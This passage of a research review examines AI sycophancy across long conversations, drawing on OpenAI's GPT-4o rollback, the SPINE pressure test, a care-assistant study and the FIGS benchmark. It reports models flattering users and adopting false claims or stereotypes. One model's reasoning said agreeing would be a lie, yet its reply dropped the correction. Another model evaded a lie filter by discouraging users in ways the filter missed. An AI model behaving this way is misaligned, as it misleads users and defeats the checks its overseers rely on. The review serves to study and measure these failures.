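A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

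The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

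OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good user results. The trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

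Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. A post from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

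Training a model on user satisfaction over a longer period should help reduce flattery if people tire of it. But it can also strengthen the model's incentive to influence users, so a user who is still satisfied months later may have been well served or may have come to depend on the model's praise.

OpenAI's explanation fits the simulated experiment, but it is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. The posts don't report a test that removed only the ratings, so we can't measure how much the ratings contributed.

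*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also supports the idea that sycophancy earns good ratings. In the study, people discussed their opinions with a voice-based model. When the model was more sycophantic, people felt better about the conversation, thought the model was more aligned with them and found it more persuasive. Yet sycophancy had no detectable association with whether their opinions changed. The researchers didn't control how sycophantic each conversation was, so agreeable people may have both drawn out more sycophancy and given higher ratings. Still, the result is a reason not to use satisfaction, or even how persuasive a model seems, to measure whether it has influenced someone.

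### Giving in under repeated pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models hold a correct position when a user keeps disagreeing. A language model played a confident but mistaken user for up to 25 turns and was never allowed to change its position. It read each reply, chose from 23 kinds of fallacy or plain disagreement, and wrote a new one-sentence challenge.

In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held that position until turn 12. It then wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would include a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

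The test used 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 that assumed a stereotype. A conversation counted as a collapse if the model stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The table gives the cumulative percentage of conversations that collapsed. This percentage includes a few conversations where the model didn't state the correct position to begin with.

| Model | False claims: by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
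|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

All of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses over stereotypes came after turn five, so a five-turn test would have missed them. The models resisted stereotypes better than false claims. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches a model to keep correcting a persistent user. But the models still collapsed in at least a fifth of conversations about stereotypes, even under a strict definition of collapse. One reply advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country was out to get them, and it didn't count because it didn't state the stereotype as true.

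These figures don't show that the models became more likely to give in at each turn as the conversations grew, because a cumulative rate rises even if the chance per turn stays the same. A model with a constant 4% chance of giving in at each turn would do so in 18% of conversations by turn five and 64% by turn 25.

We can get closer to the answer by looking only at conversations in which a model hadn't yet collapsed. With false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 42% of conversations in the first five turns. It then collapsed in 34% of the remaining conversations in turns 6–10, 21% in turns 11–15, and 7% in each of the last two blocks of five turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 51% in the first block to 86% in the second. For all four models, however, the rate was lower after turn 10 than in turns 6–10. This may be because the models had already collapsed on the questions where they were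 least secure, so the totals could still hide a growing weakness on each question.

The kind of pressure mattered. By turn five, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of conversations about false claims with the adaptive simulated user, but in only 20% of equally long conversations where the challenges came from fixed scripts. Emotional appeals seemed more effective than other challenges, since the model's position weakened after 44% of them, compared with 20–26% of the others. But that user chose its tactics in response to the model's replies, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

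When a model gave in, its written reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of cases, depending on the model and type of question. If this is approval-seeking, teaching the model more facts won't fix it, because the model often has the right answer already.

Another reason for caution is that Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the replies and was itself tested, although its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's 88% of the time. Few real people would also repeat a mistaken claim 24 times in new words, so SPINE is better seen as a stress test than as an estimate of how often this happens.

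*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) looks at shorter conversations about opinions. A judge model classified the reply at each of five turns in 300 conversations. Only 31.5% of conversations got the same verdict at every turn. When the simulated user held a view, 44% of conversations started with a reply that didn't match it and ended with one that did. The model tended to agree at once when the user debated it, but gave in gradually when the user asked direct questions.

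Some of this movement may come from the judge's errors. If a judge misclassified one reply in 20 at random, about 23% of stable conversations would have at least one wrong verdict. To estimate the effect of the user's view, we would also have to subtract the conversations that moved away from it.

### Long conversations and troubled conversations

In logs of real chats, a fault can seem to become more common later in conversations even if the model's behaviour doesn't change during any of them. Suppose 900 ordinary conversations last four turns each and 100 troubled ones last 20. The model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time in ordinary conversations and 5% of the time in troubled ones, at every turn. In the first four turns, 1.4% of all replies are harmful. After that, only the troubled conversations remain, so the rate rises to 5%.

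This can't explain the SPINE results, because the researchers chose the questions in advance and ended a conversation only when the model collapsed or reached turn 25. But length and pressure are hard to separate in SPINE, since every extra turn brings another challenge. Every version of the test that Tang and colleagues compared applies some pressure. A cleaner experiment would present the same challenge after two, ten and 25 turns of friendly conversation about something else. If the model gave in more often after 25 turns, length itself would be a cause.

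*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eighty adults aged 65 to 80 talked to ARC, a voice assistant built on GPT-4o, over three days. ARC ran six types of session, including check-ins on mood and memory, conversations about the past, and planning for physical health. Each had a plan for what ARC should cover and what it shouldn't do. During a mood check-in, for instance, it should ask about symptoms but not give advice.

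Across the 449 sessions analysed, 10.5% of ARC's replies departed from the plan. In the physical health sessions, the rate rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. In three other types of session, it peaked at 20–30% in the later part.

Length alone doesn't explain this well. Conversations about the past were slightly longer than physical health sessions (an average of 21 messages versus 20, counting both speakers), but only 2% of ARC's replies in them departed from the plan, compared with 24% in physical health. If length were the cause, departures would also be most frequent in the final part of the session, but they peaked earlier. The physical health sessions started with the person's goals and habits and moved on to planning changes. ARC may have departed from the plan more often later because planning offers more chances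 to overstep.

The percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.4-mini labelled the replies, and its session-level rates agreed only weakly with human labels on 36 test sessions. In a separate check of 12 sessions, it found 15 of the 30 departures that people had found and raised no false alarms. The physical health sessions averaged ten replies from ARC, so each tenth of a session contained about one reply. Viranda and colleagues treat the timing as exploratory and didn't test it statistically. Their main finding is that ARC more often failed by leaving out parts of the plan.

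If length does cause behaviour drift, one possible reason is that a model's own replies accumulate in the text it reads. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) develops this idea as a theory and illustrates it with an invented scene rather than data. In the scene, an exhausted user repeatedly refuses to write a report for their manager that night. The chatbot keeps finding easier ways to do it, and finally says that the user still talking is a sign that they don't really want to give up.

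Yao separates what a message literally says from what the model infers about the user. Each reply reflects an inference, such as "this person cares most about keeping their job", and stays in the conversation, where it affects how the model interprets the next message. If this continues, earlier inferences can outweigh the user's latest words, until the model interprets even a refusal as a request for a better plan. To the user, the model may seem to understand them better and better.

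The first part of this account is plausible. In the experiments by Li, Li and colleagues, replacing a model's earlier replies changed its final answer even though the user's messages stayed the same. The available evidence suggests that drift can also reverse during a conversation. In SPINE, models sometimes returned to the correct position after partly giving in, and ARC's departures from the plan became less frequent after their peak. This is evidence against Yao's stronger claim that drift can slow but never reverse during a conversation, so that only ending the conversation can stop it. Yao also assumes that chat models choose replies that keep people talking, but whether they do depends on how developers train them.

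### Evaluating the whole session

Some faults can't be seen by reading a single reply. "Your flight is booked" is false if the booking failed two steps earlier, and agreeing that a speech is short enough is inconsistent if the model said the opposite a moment ago. Omissions are even harder to spot, because every reply can be sensible while the session leaves out something important. In its physical health sessions, ARC covered only about 54% of the required evidence-based components, such as helping people explore their motivation and plan a change, but participants still gave it generally favourable ratings.

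FIGS evaluates complete conversations for sycophancy. A simulated user sends five messages, following a plan but reacting to the model's replies, and a judge model then reads the whole transcript. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy. The other 110 test whether the model acknowledges what people share about their feelings and circumstances, describes it accurately and respects their choices. In one scenario, an employee anxious about a performance review presses the model to help manipulate test data.

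With ordinary instructions, the eight tested models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. The most common failure was giving in to pressure. Every model revised its position whenever the user provided good evidence, so they seem to err by yielding too easily rather than by being stubborn.

Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test of only opening replies would have missed nearly all of them. But four of the five replies come after the first, so we would expect 80% even if failures were spread evenly, and the scenarios are designed to build up pressure. The figure is good evidence for testing beyond the first reply, but weaker evidence that models get worse as conversations get longer.

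*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models. This comparison uses only the models' replies to 60 opening messages, so it cannot show whether newer models have become better or worse at handling later turns.

Looking at the whole conversation also shows when a remedy causes a new problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failures to respond properly to the person rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to respond properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A test that measured only sycophancy would have shown improvement in both models and missed the increase in other failures.

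Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of this downside. In the four models that received them, sycophancy fell by roughly half or more without any increase in the other failures. But the researchers wrote these instructions to match their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, so the failure rates don't estimate how often people encounter sycophancy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also one of the eight models tested, and this selection may make it look worse relative to the others. The judge scores each conversation by its worst reply, which gives longer conversations more chances to fail. To compare conversations of different lengths fairly, an evaluation should report failures per reply as well as per conversation.

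Whole-session tests also take a lot of computation. A chat model normally receives the full conversation again at every turn. If all turns are equally long, a 25-turn conversation gives it about 22 times as much text to process as a five-turn one, and the model simulating the user must process the conversation too. Tang and colleagues limited each part of SPINE to 100 questions for this reason. With 100 questions, a collapse rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. Reusing stored computations can reduce the processing, but it doesn't increase the number of independent conversations.

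Judging a transcript is also harder than checking an answer. On new test conversations, the FIGS judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for responding to the person, where 1 is perfect. People agreed with each other about as well on an earlier set, so part of the difficulty is that the boundaries are unclear. A stronger user simulator exposed more failures to respond to what people had shared, but sycophancy rates stayed about the same.

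Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using the judge as a training reward to partly offset this drawback, because a model could learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules instead of behaving better. In the booking experiment, the model similarly stopped telling the lies that the filter caught and started discouraging users in ways that the filter missed.
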